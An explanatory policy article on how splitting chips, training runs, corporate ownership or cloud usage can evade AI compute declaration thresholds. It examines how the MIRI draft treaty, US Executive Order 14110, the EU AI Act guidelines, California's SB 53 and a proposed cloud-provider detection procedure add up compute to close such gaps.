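# Aggregation and anti-structuring rules for AI compute declaration thresholds

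## How splitting defeats a compute threshold

A compute declaration threshold is a quantity of computing power above which a law or treaty obliges someone to report to an authority. In AI policy, "compute" usually means both the specialised chips used to build and run AI systems and the arithmetic those chips perform. Lawmakers took an interest in counting compute because the most capable AI models have so far needed very large amounts of both. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal article, treats such a threshold as a filter that separates the few models that may deserve closer scrutiny from the many that do not, and spares small companies and academic researchers the paperwork. Compute suits this purpose because people can count it and developers can estimate the amount before training begins.

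Someone with a large amount of compute can divide it into pieces that each stay under the declaration threshold. If the authority compares each piece with the threshold separately, nobody owes a declaration. This is called structuring, a term from the reporting of cash transactions to financial authorities. Lawmakers can respond with rules that add the pieces together or rules that forbid splitting compute to avoid a declaration.

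### Capacity and use

A threshold can apply to capacity, which is the number of calculations, such as additions or multiplications, that a set of chips can do each second. Capacity is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A threshold can also apply to use, which is the total number of operations (FLOP) a developer uses for a training run, the long computation that turns data into a working model. FLOP equals FLOP/s multiplied by time (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). A law can also set its threshold as a number of chips.

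Whether a threshold measures capacity or use affects who must report and when. A capacity threshold places the duty on whoever has the chips, even if they sit idle. A use threshold can place it on a developer who owns no chips, or on the company that rents them out. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, contained both kinds of threshold. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), firms had to report computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast internal networks, and cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act relies on a use threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the model's provider.

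Because chips differ in speed, treaty drafters often express capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. A chip twice as fast counts as two. Ten thousand H100-equivalents therefore come to just under 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

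*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals on international AI agreements and their verification, and finds that four name thresholds. One is the MIRI draft. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. In the table, "regulated" means that the activity needs a licence or is monitored.

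| Proposal | Training run, regulated above | Training run, prohibited above | Capacity, regulated above | Capacity, prohibited above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | none given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none given | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000) |
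| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100-equivalents) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000) |

The conversions in brackets assume 16-bit arithmetic. The MIRI draft has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed when the treaty took effect.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a company has 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the law requires a declaration only for sets above 16, with each set considered separately. If the company keeps all the chips in a single hall, it must declare them. If it splits them into 625 sets of 16, no set is above the threshold, so it does not have to declare any of them. Its total capacity is unchanged, but the amount it must declare falls from 10,000 H100-equivalents to zero.

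Splitting defeats other thresholds in the same way. A holder with a total of C needs at least C divided by T pieces to stay within a threshold of T, so changing the threshold changes only the number of pieces needed. If an authority applied the table's licensing thresholds to one set at a time, the holder of the 10,000 H100-equivalents could avoid Aguirre's by dividing them into ten equal sets, and Miotti and colleagues' by dividing them into a hundred. Splitting can also defeat thresholds on use. Training that takes 6 × 10²² FLOP is six times the MIRI draft's reporting level, but if the developer can present it as ten runs of 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, none of them is reportable.

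Exempting small sets of chips makes sense because they compute slowly, but splitting undermines that reason. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, on realistic but optimistic assumptions, would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which their draft prohibits training. A set that slow is tolerable if it operates alone. But 625 such sets working together could do the same two years of computation in roughly 28 hours, before any losses from working apart. The exemption is therefore safe only if the sets are independent, and under the simple rule nobody checks whether they are.

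An authority also cannot count on finding the pieces by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents when nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They caution that the figure rests on one analysis of open sources and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues similarly expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find and sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. The company in the example has therefore moved its chips from a facility that an authority might well have noticed without a declaration to smaller ones that the authority would have to rely mostly on declarations to find.

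### Four ways of splitting

The simplest way to split compute is to put chips in several buildings, so that an authority that counts by building records several small totals. Developers once trained large models in a single data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) surveys the advances that have made it possible to train across several sites. In principle, the authority can reverse this kind of split fairly easily by asking the owner for the total, since the owner has a record of everything it owns.

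An owner can also divide chips among several companies without moving them. If 625 companies own 16 H100-equivalents each, an authority that counts by company finds 625 small holdings, even if all the chips are in the same hall and one person directs every company. Avellar and Grunewald, who write about US export controls on AI chips, note that buyers trying to evade those controls often hide their owners behind shell companies. For high-risk sales, they propose that exporters collect the names of parent companies and beneficial owners, along with the size of each shareholding. An authority would need much the same information to add up holdings across companies. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that screening may still miss a sophisticated buyer if the company data are incomplete or out of date.

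A third possibility arises when the law ties a threshold to a period of time. Avellar and Grunewald give the examples of a set number of restricted chips bought within 12 months and a set number of chip-hours used in a quarter. Under the quarterly trigger, a customer who uses 80 per cent of the threshold every quarter uses 3.2 times the threshold over the year without ever having to be reported. How much this matters depends on the look-back period, over which the authority adds up separate transactions or runs. Capacity thresholds look less exposed because they count the chips present on a given day, but chips can be moved between inspections. The MIRI draft therefore forbids rotating small stockpiles among sites to defeat monitoring.

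A customer can also split work between cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. A customer who rents from four of them has no chips to declare, and each provider knows only what it supplied. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cloud providers' billing and usage records as the most immediately available means of monitoring, but points out that they do not give a total across providers. A customer turned away by one provider can spread the work over other providers or jurisdictions. Kryś and colleagues call dividing a training run among providers "compute structuring" and expect it to be hard to detect unless providers share information. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers share information, in a form that protects customers' privacy.

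In this last split, the customer may be the only one who knows the total across the four providers, and the customer has a reason not to report it. An owner with many buildings, by contrast, leaves deeds and purchase records in its own name. Ansari observes that the thresholds in the EU Act and the former US order depended on figures that companies reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. That is a weakness of any declaration system, but it is worse when no one else could supply the total even if asked.

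A company can also combine these splits. Four subsidiaries that each rent from two providers produce eight separate totals. If a law required each subsidiary's two providers to pool their records, four totals would still remain, one per subsidiary.

### Adding up, or forbidding the split

An aggregation rule requires the authority or the declarant to add separate pieces together before comparing the total with the threshold, whatever the reason for the split. If the law counts all of one owner's sets together, the company in the example again has 10,000 H100-equivalents and must file a declaration. The EU's AI Act already contains a modest rule of this type. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is cumulative, so the provider must count synthetic data generation and later fine-tuning along with the main training run. Recording these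 stages separately therefore doesn't lower the total.

Under an aggregation rule, the authority has to prove little beyond the quantities and the link between the pieces, but the rule applies regardless of why the hardware is spread out. A company that keeps 16 H100-equivalents in each of 40 offices for the staff there would have to declare 640, even though it never had a larger set to split and never thought about the threshold.

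An anti-avoidance clause would not apply to that company, because such a clause disregards or punishes only arrangements made to escape the threshold. Article V of the MIRI draft has one, which bars the states that join from disaggregating, concealing or reassigning chips to evade the duty to declare them or to bring a set below the size the draft covers. The clause works alongside an aggregation rule in the draft's definition of a covered chip cluster, which adds up chips that share a site or a network.

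A clause of this kind can reach a split that its drafters did not foresee, which no list of things to be added can do, but it is hard to prove that a split was meant to avoid the threshold. Companies spread chips over several sites to get enough electricity, form subsidiaries for tax and liability reasons, and rent from more than one provider in case one fails. A company that split its chips to stay under the threshold can offer any of these explanations, and sometimes it will be true. "Disaggregate" and "reassign" also most naturally describe chips that were once together, so a buyer who acquired chips in lots of 16 from the start is harder to reach under that wording. A plain rule of addition would arguably reach that buyer more easily.

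Both answers depend on first choosing a counting unit, which is the thing whose total the authority compares with the threshold. An aggregation rule needs one to specify whose chips, or which chips, go into the sum. An anti-avoidance clause needs one because an authority must be able to say what the reportable whole was before it can accuse someone of breaking it up.

Published proposals disagree on the unit for which compute should be totalled. The MIRI draft starts from a set of chips at one site or on one network. Heim and colleagues deliberately prefer the legal entity that owns and operates data centres to the buildings themselves. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits for cloud companies that would total compute by customer. Koopmanschap and Barten make the most demanding proposal, that all combinations of chips above the threshold must be monitored. Taken literally, with a threshold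 of 16 H100-equivalents, this would cover any 17 H100 chips anywhere in the world, so no chip would be exempt and the threshold would have no effect. Drafters therefore have to limit which chips are counted together, and a splitter who reads the law will know where to divide them.

Suppose, finally, that the 625 sets are at 625 sites and belong to 25 companies with 25 sets each, and that the companies are under common control, meaning that one person decides how all of them act. An authority that counts by site receives no declarations. If it counts by company, it receives 25 accurate declarations of 400 H100-equivalents each, with nothing to show that the companies are connected. If it counts by controller, it receives a single declaration of 10,000. If it counts across the whole state, the 10,000 is part of a national total, from which the authority could tell that the capacity exists but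 not who directs it.

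## Counting chips by location and connection

The MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, counts chips together if they share a place, a fast connection or a task, regardless of who owns them. A group that totals more than 16 H100-equivalents is a covered chip cluster, while smaller groups may stay outside the system. The state with jurisdiction over a covered cluster must keep it in a declared facility and open it to monitoring. The state must also register the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The first register is due within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, with updates at least every 90 days.

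### How the chips add up

The first published version of the draft, from November 2025, rates an H100 at 990 trillion FLOP/s (990 TFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic. The limit is therefore 16 × 990 = 15,840 TFLOP/s. A later text uses 989, which lowers the limit to 15,824 TFLOP/s but makes no practical difference.

Both versions also express the limit as total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so that an authority can compare chips rated at different precisions. One H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16, or 15,840, and sixteen have 253,440. The figure 15,840 appears in the draft as both one chip's TPP and sixteen chips' speed, because the number of bits and the number of chips are both 16.

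Scher and colleagues give the example of three servers in the same building, each with eight H100s. Together they have 24 chips and 23,760 TFLOP/s, which is 1.5 times the limit, so they are a covered cluster. Two such servers have exactly 16 chips and are not covered, because the definition requires more than 16. Article V is slightly inconsistent with this, since it describes exempt sets as those with fewer than 16. The definition presumably governs, but the two provisions ought to match, because someone splitting up a cluster to avoid the rules would be most likely to build sets of exactly 16.

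The sum uses each chip's rated speed, so an owner cannot reduce it by running the chips slowly or leaving them idle. Under Article V, broken, surplus and decommissioned chips also count as working chips until the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would coordinate verification, arranges for their destruction to be certified.

### Three ways to link two sets

The definition begins with "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit. Read literally, "any set" would cover any 17 H100s in the world, as Koopmanschap and Barten's proposal would, and make the rest of the definition redundant. Scher and colleagues evidently mean something narrower. Their commentary refers to sets of interconnected chips, and Article V lets small stockpiles stay unmonitored as long as nobody aggregates or networks them into a cluster, which would make no sense if they already formed one. Which chips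 count together therefore depends on the definition of a networked cluster. Chips form one if they are physically co-located, if their machines have more than 25 Gbit/s of bandwidth between them, or if they are networked to perform workloads together.

Suppose there are two sets of 16 H100s, each exempt on its own. In the two-city cases below, a 10 Gbit/s connection joins them.

| Situation | Same place? | Over 25 Gbit/s? | Joint work? | Result |
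|---|---|---|---|---|
| One building | Yes | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | One covered cluster of 32 |
| Two cities, separate work | No | No | No | Two exempt sets of 16 |
| Two cities, joint work | No | No | Yes | One covered cluster of 32 |

In the first case, the two sets form a cluster because they are co-located, even if they belong to rival companies and no cable runs between them. An inspector can establish this by walking through the building and counting the chips, without knowing what they are doing. Some cases are harder to decide because the draft does not define "physically co-located". The three-server example covers a single building, but not two buildings on one campus or on opposite sides of a road. Clean air regulators have faced the same question about neighbouring industrial sites.

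In the second case none of the links exists, but the two sets could still be a covered cluster if the connection between them is fast enough. With a 40 Gbit/s line between the cities, they would be covered even if they never exchanged data, because the bandwidth test measures what the connection could carry. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 25 Gbit/s because that is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people would not cross it by accident. The test adds up the bandwidth between machines, so three 10 Gbit/s lines count as 30 Gbit/s, and an owner cannot get under the limit by dividing the connection.

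An inspector can check bandwidth without knowing what the chips do, by looking at network equipment and the capacity of the lines. However, the wording is too unclear to apply consistently. The sum should include only the bandwidth between the two sets. Servers standing side by side often have links much faster than 25 Gbit/s, so if local links counted, any two sets would exceed the limit, however slow the line between them. The draft also leaves unclear whether connections over the public internet count. Two data centres with no direct line could exchange data at more than 25 Gbit/s if each had a 100 Gbit/s internet connection. But so could many other pairs, and a rule that joined them all would be close to the literal reading of "any set".

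In the third case, chips count together only because they work together, so the inspector does have to know what they are doing. The treaty's arrangements for verifying chip use apply at declared clusters. A set of 16 chips is not a declared cluster, so nobody routinely monitors its work, even though that work is what would make it part of one. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI acknowledges that the definition already covered chips working together from different places, but that this was hard to enforce. Whistleblowers or challenge inspections could expose such a link. These inspections may be random or target a site that a state suspects, but inspectors would still have to find evidence at one small site that tied it to the others.

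The joint-work test may also cover too much. A retailer might keep a few chips in each of 40 shops, all running copies of the same customer-service model and passing requests to one another at busy times. These chips are arguably "networked to perform workloads together", though they are not training anything. To exclude this arrangement, the drafters would have to say which kinds of workload count, and inspectors would then need to know even more about what the chips do.

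### The memory limit

In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit to the definition. A set of chips is now also a covered cluster if it has more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the AI chips. This equals the memory of 16 H100s at 80 GB each. MIRI added the limit because it thought a limit on speed alone left too much room to train a large model across many small, unregistered sets.

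The amendment affects chips that have more memory for their speed than an H100. For example, a chip might be as fast as an H100 but have 160 GB of memory. Nine of these chips count as only nine H100-equivalents, well within the limit on speed, but their combined 1,440 GB of memory now makes them a covered cluster. An inspector can determine both memory and speed from the chips' specifications.

The amendment adds memory as a second quantity to total but does not change which chips are counted together. Two sets of 16 H100s in different cities have 1,280 GB of memory each, exactly at the limit, and remain exempt if they are connected by a slow line and do separate work. The results in the table are therefore the same under both wordings. Someone splitting a cluster to avoid declaring it would need more pieces if the chips had a lot of memory, but could still keep the pieces separate.

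The later version of the full draft includes the memory limit, but *Article II*, the definitions page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), still has the older wording without it. According to a note on that page, the limit of 16 is twice the one the book gives as clearly safe, which suggests that even 16 is a compromise.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers what governments could do if training across small sets became a serious problem. A memory cap might be enough. If not, governments could lower the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster, but this would make tracking compute harder and more intrusive. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit, but say they chose 16 partly because anything smaller would be increasingly infeasible to enforce. If the limit were halved, someone splitting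 up chips to stay under it would need only twice as many sets, and each set would be harder to find.

### Watching sales

The tests of place, bandwidth and work all apply to clusters that already exist. Article V also obliges states to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of AI chips, so that they notice new clusters being assembled. The commentary limits this duty to sales above one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues were concerned that private citizens might build an unmonitored cluster out of loose chips. They considered requiring registration of every such chip and every sale, but decided against it because they expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once states have catalogued the clusters, and expect whistleblowers to help reveal new ones.

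Sales records can show that one buyer has bought 16 chips for each of several addresses, which a visit to a building cannot. But the draft does not require states to total purchases by buyer, and it sets no look-back period. It also does not make clear whether the floor of one H100-equivalent applies to each order or to a buyer's combined orders. If it applies to each order, states would not have to watch any of the sales to someone who buys twenty H100s one at a time. The draft requires only "reasonable efforts", so a state that missed such a buyer would not necessarily be in breach.

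Other provisions may fill the gap, depending on how one reads them. Article V requires states to give the technical body at least 14 days' notice of "any planned transfer of AI chips", domestic or international, and to wait for its approval. Read literally, this covers the sale of a single chip, which would make the weaker duty to monitor sales unnecessary. A more natural reading is that the notice requirement concerns chips already in the register. The difference matters for splitting, because only under the literal reading would the technical body have a record of small transactions that it could add up by buyer.

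Article VI provides for monitoring new chips from the factory until they are installed in declared clusters, so a splitter should find it hard to obtain them without the technical body knowing. The weak point is the chips that people already owned in small lots when the treaty began.

### The American definitions

US Executive Order 14110 used similar criteria in 2023 but combined them differently. Its definition, as quoted in Baxtel's *Biden orders companies to report large compute deployments to US gov*, covered a set of machines in a single data centre, "transitively connected" by data-centre networking of over 100 Gbit/s, and capable in theory of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. "Transitively" means that machines can be linked through others, so if A has a fast connection to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the cluster even if A and C have no direct connection.

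At the MIRI draft's rating of 990 TFLOP/s per chip, 10²⁰ operations per second is about 101,000 H100-equivalents, more than 6,000 times the draft's limit. How the conditions combine is at least as important in determining whether a company can avoid a threshold by splitting its chips. The MIRI draft counts two sets of chips together if they meet any one of its conditions on location, bandwidth or joint work, so the holder has to avoid all three to have them counted separately. The Order required both a single location and a fast network, so a company could avoid it by spreading its chips across locations or using a slower network.

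A company with 120,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, would have had to report them under the Order if they were in one data centre with a fast network. If it had put 60,000 in each of two data centres, neither would have reached 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The Order would not have added them together, however fast the connection between them, and even if both were training the same model. Under the MIRI draft, each half would be several thousand times the threshold for a covered cluster.

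Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, points out that the single-site restriction also affected the Order's training threshold. In the part of the Order on models that could assist malicious cyber activity, 10²⁶ operations counted only if the developer performed them on a cluster of this kind, so a run of that size spread over several data centres might have fallen outside that provision. Harned contrasts the Order with California's proposed SB 1047, which used the same bandwidth and speed figures but did not require a single data centre.

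The Order's drafters arguably had less need to guard against splitting, because their cluster provision only required a report. A company with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have had to rearrange an enormous investment just to avoid filing one. The MIRI draft prohibits training above a certain size, so a developer who wants to train above it has a much stronger reason to stay out of the register.

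In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the Order's reporting requirements. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the rule kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second and raised the minimum network speed to 300 Gbit/s. The higher speed would have exempted machines with slower connections. But the law firm's summary mentions no requirement that the machines be in one data centre. If the rule had none, two data centres joined by a fast enough line could have counted as one cluster, and the company with 60,000 H100-equivalents in each would have had to report if it used such a line.

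The text in the Federal Register (2024) placed the reporting duty on companies, individuals and other organisations that acquire, develop or possess a cluster. They would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, including each cluster's location and computing power. A company that fell below the threshold would have had to keep filing until it had confirmed for seven quarters that nothing had changed. This would have made it harder to split a cluster after declaring it, because the company would have had to keep reporting for another 21 months. It would not have affected a company that spread its chips out from the start and never filed a report.

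The rule does not appear to have been finalised. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as still a proposal, based on a copy from November 2024. President Trump revoked the underlying Order in January 2025.

### Leaving ownership out

None of these capacity tests depends on who owns or controls the chips. The proposed American rule referred to possession only to identify who had to report a qualifying cluster. A company with five clusters, each just under 10²⁰ operations per second and without fast connections between them, would have had no cluster to report.

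The same gap exists at the MIRI draft's smaller scale. A company that keeps 16 H100s in each of 625 towns, with slow connections between the sites and separate work at each, has no covered cluster. If it bought the chips in lots of 16 from the start, the draft's ban on disaggregating chips may not apply either, and the authority has no company-wide total under the definition from which to begin a case.

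Leaving ownership out nevertheless has advantages. An inspector can count chips and trace cables in a building without knowing anything about the companies that use it. If 625 shell companies each own 16 H100s in one hall, the chips count as 10,000 H100-equivalents under the MIRI draft, and nobody has to find out who is behind the companies. A rule based on ownership would start with company records, which may be false, out of date or held in another country. Owners can also change those records in an afternoon, while moving thousands of chips takes time and leaves traces.

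Location and connection are also closer than ownership to what makes a collection of chips worrying, because chips have to work together to train a large model. A bank with a few chips in each of its branches may own many in total but have no practical way to use them as one machine. Two unrelated companies whose servers share a fast network in the same hall could pool their chips with little effort. If the authority is concerned about the ability to train large models, there is a case for requiring a declaration for the shared hall but not for the bank.

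This approach is workable in the MIRI draft partly because the draft places its duties on states. If several tenants with ten H100s each rent space in the same building, each is below the limit, but the state must still declare the building if the total is above 16. A domestic law that copied the definition would have to name someone to file. The landlord is the obvious candidate, since a tenant may not know what is in the next room. But a landlord who only supplies space and electricity may not know exactly which chips the tenants have installed, so the law would have to give the landlord a right to ask.

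The argument for counting chips by physical connection is weakest when an owner can connect separate sets later. Two sets in different cities may do separate work for months and then begin a joint task without any chips being moved. Under the MIRI draft, they would become a covered cluster only then, and the authority would have had no earlier reason to know that the same person could direct both. Whether the count needs to include ownership therefore depends largely on how useful slow connections are for training. Scher and colleagues chose the 25 Gbit/s limit to make it difficult to train across separate small sets. If better methods make slower connections sufficient, the bandwidth test will be less able to distinguish sets that can train together from those that can't, and an authority will have more reason to know who controls them.

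## Adding up training compute across runs, accounts and cloud providers

Under a threshold on compute use, each run that goes into a model adds to that model's total, which never falls. A developer who trains a model in ten stages, or through ten cloud accounts, still ends up with one model, and a law can apply the threshold to all the operations that went into it. The law has to specify which operations count, and an authority that does not want to rely on the developer's figure needs another way to calculate the total.

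### What the European Union counts

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate that total. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

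The provider must count the compute. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It must generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the long first run that gives it general abilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, even after the model is on sale. The guidelines set no time limit after which old runs stop counting.

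Suppose a provider uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, 10²⁴ to generate synthetic training data that it keeps private, and 1.5 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning. Each stage is below the threshold, but the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the presumption applies. Discarding nine-tenths of the synthetic data would not lower the total, because the compute used to generate the discarded samples still counts.

The European Commission excludes compute that did not feed into the model directly, such as safety tests, failed experiments and the generation of data that anyone can download. When a new model learns from an older model's outputs, a technique called distillation, the Commission also excludes the compute used to train the older model. If the developer instead starts from the older model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), that compute counts in full. The two techniques can serve similar purposes,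 so a developer close to the threshold may have a good reason to prefer distillation.

The guidelines let providers estimate the total, for example by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for a model trained with 370,000 hours of H100 time, assuming the chips achieved half their rated speed. An estimate may be wrong by up to 30 per cent of the reported figure, as long as it is the provider's best judgement. A provider could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model that took 1.17 × 10²⁵.

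A provider must estimate the model's training compute before the large run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass the threshold. If the first estimate is too low to require notice, the provider must keep tracking the total for as long as the model exists. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce these duties with fines, according to its *General FAQ*.

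### When another company continues the training

Training compute is harder to add up when different companies carry out different stages. If a consortium has several organisations develop a model for it, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, responsible for the whole model. But a company that takes someone else's finished model and trains it further, without acting for the original provider, becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. As a rough test, the change is significant if the new training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

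If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of a legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission, but it only has to document its own changes.

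The one-third test leaves a gap. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and three unconnected companies then train it further, one after another, using 2.7 × 10²⁴ each. Training the final model took 1.71 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, well above the threshold. But none of the three companies used a third of the original's compute, so none of them becomes a provider under the test. The original provider does not have to count their compute either, because they were not acting on its behalf. If they were, it would have to count all of their compute, even though the amount is the same.

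The European Commission says it will decide case by case who really made a modification, and that control over the model's weights may be an important factor. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises a later Commission FAQ, which includes operational control of the resulting system as another factor. The guidelines do not specify whether two modifications by the same company add up. A company that used 20 per cent of the original compute in spring and another 20 per cent in autumn would exceed one third only if the two were added together. Adding them seems the better reading, since otherwise the result would depend on how the company divided its work.

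The gap is partly deliberate. The Commission wanted to spare the many small firms that adapt existing models, and when it wrote the guidelines, it believed few modifications came near the one-third threshold. It expects that number to grow and says its approach may change.

The Commission is also under pressure to change the 10²⁵ threshold, which it can do without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. A higher threshold would mean fewer notifications, but it would also allow larger pieces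 of a split training run to stay below it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A developer who trains one model in five runs of 3 × 10²⁵ operations each must therefore add them up, and the model is covered because the total is 1.5 × 10²⁶.

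SB 53 also adds up revenue across affiliates. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing risk, fall on large frontier developers. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes these as developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A group with revenue of $600 million therefore cannot avoid those duties by training its models in a subsidiary that earns $20 million. Affiliates count only toward revenue. The compute test applies to the model and to whoever "trained or initiated the training" of it (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). "Initiated" arguably covers a parent company that tells its subsidiaries to train a model in stages, but a court would have to decide.

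Under California's SB 53, small independent developers have lighter duties even if they pass 10²⁶ operations. In its findings, the legislature accepts that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York amended its own frontier developer law, the RAISE Act, after passage to bring it closer to California's.

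### Checking the sum from outside

All these laws leave it to the developer to add up its training compute. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a procedure by which cloud providers and a regulator could do this independently.

The provider first sorts jobs, the separate pieces of work that customers submit to it. If a customer declares a job as training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise it compares the job's total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between machines with a threshold for each. A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, and a job that reaches one or two counts as potentially training. The provider sets aside any job that reaches none.

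Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ total operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in the former US executive order, to catch pieces of a larger run. They give no figure for the speed threshold, but say it should be low enough that anyone staying below it would need at least three to four years to train a frontier model. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three years takes about 10¹⁸ operations per second, or a little over 1,000 H100-equivalents running at their full rated speed.

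The second step gathers all of one customer's possible training jobs and finds those that ran one after another. The procedure adds up their operations and divides the total by their running time to get an average speed. It then adds together jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. Finally, it combines both kinds of group. If the total reaches the legal threshold, or the average speed reaches the speed threshold, the regulator inspects the customer.

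If the developer with five runs of 3 × 10²⁵ operations rents all its chips from one provider under one name, all five runs count toward the sum, because each is thirty times the 10²⁴ threshold. After three runs the total is 9 × 10²⁵, still below 10²⁶. The fourth brings it to 1.2 × 10²⁶ and triggers an inspection, possibly before that run begins, because the procedure includes jobs that a customer has submitted but not started. The speed test might trigger an inspection sooner, because a first run lasting 60 days would average about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, well above a threshold of 10¹⁸.

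The procedure adds up compute across all of a customer's jobs, whereas the laws count it separately for each model. A laboratory that trained five unrelated models with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP each would also reach 1.5 × 10²⁶ and face an inspection, even though no single model came near California's threshold. The provider cannot tell the two cases apart because it does not see the customer's code or data. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect that few companies can afford frontier training, and think a missed run would be worse than an unnecessary inspection. But a threshold of about 1,000 H100-equivalents would probably catch many ordinary customers too.

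The procedure also needs a look-back period, which its design leaves unclear. The formal version starts from a list of jobs that are running or waiting to run. Read strictly, this excludes finished jobs, so if a customer submitted five runs, each only after the last had ended, they would never be on the list together. Seferis and Fist must intend providers to keep records of finished jobs, or the test for successive runs would achieve little. They assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, and they would regard a delay of three years or more as effectively safe because the rest of the field would have moved on. That suggests keeping records for at least three years.

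### What the procedure assumes

Seferis and Fist support their method by going through the ways a developer might split a run and explaining why each would be detectable. They report no experiment or trial with a cloud provider, and they say the public records of cloud jobs are not representative of frontier training. They also say the method would fail for parallel jobs that can contribute to one model while exchanging almost no data. "Likely feasible" is a fair description of the design at this stage, but nobody yet knows how many split runs it would miss or how many innocent customers it would flag.

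It also depends on there being fewer than ten cloud providers able to host frontier training, so that sharing reports among them is manageable. That count may leave out relevant providers, because one that could never host a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations may be able to host a fifth of it. At half their rated speed, about 7,000 H100s could perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, and fewer than 250 could perform 10²⁴. The sum is complete only if every provider that can host part of a run reports, including those too small to train a frontier model themselves.

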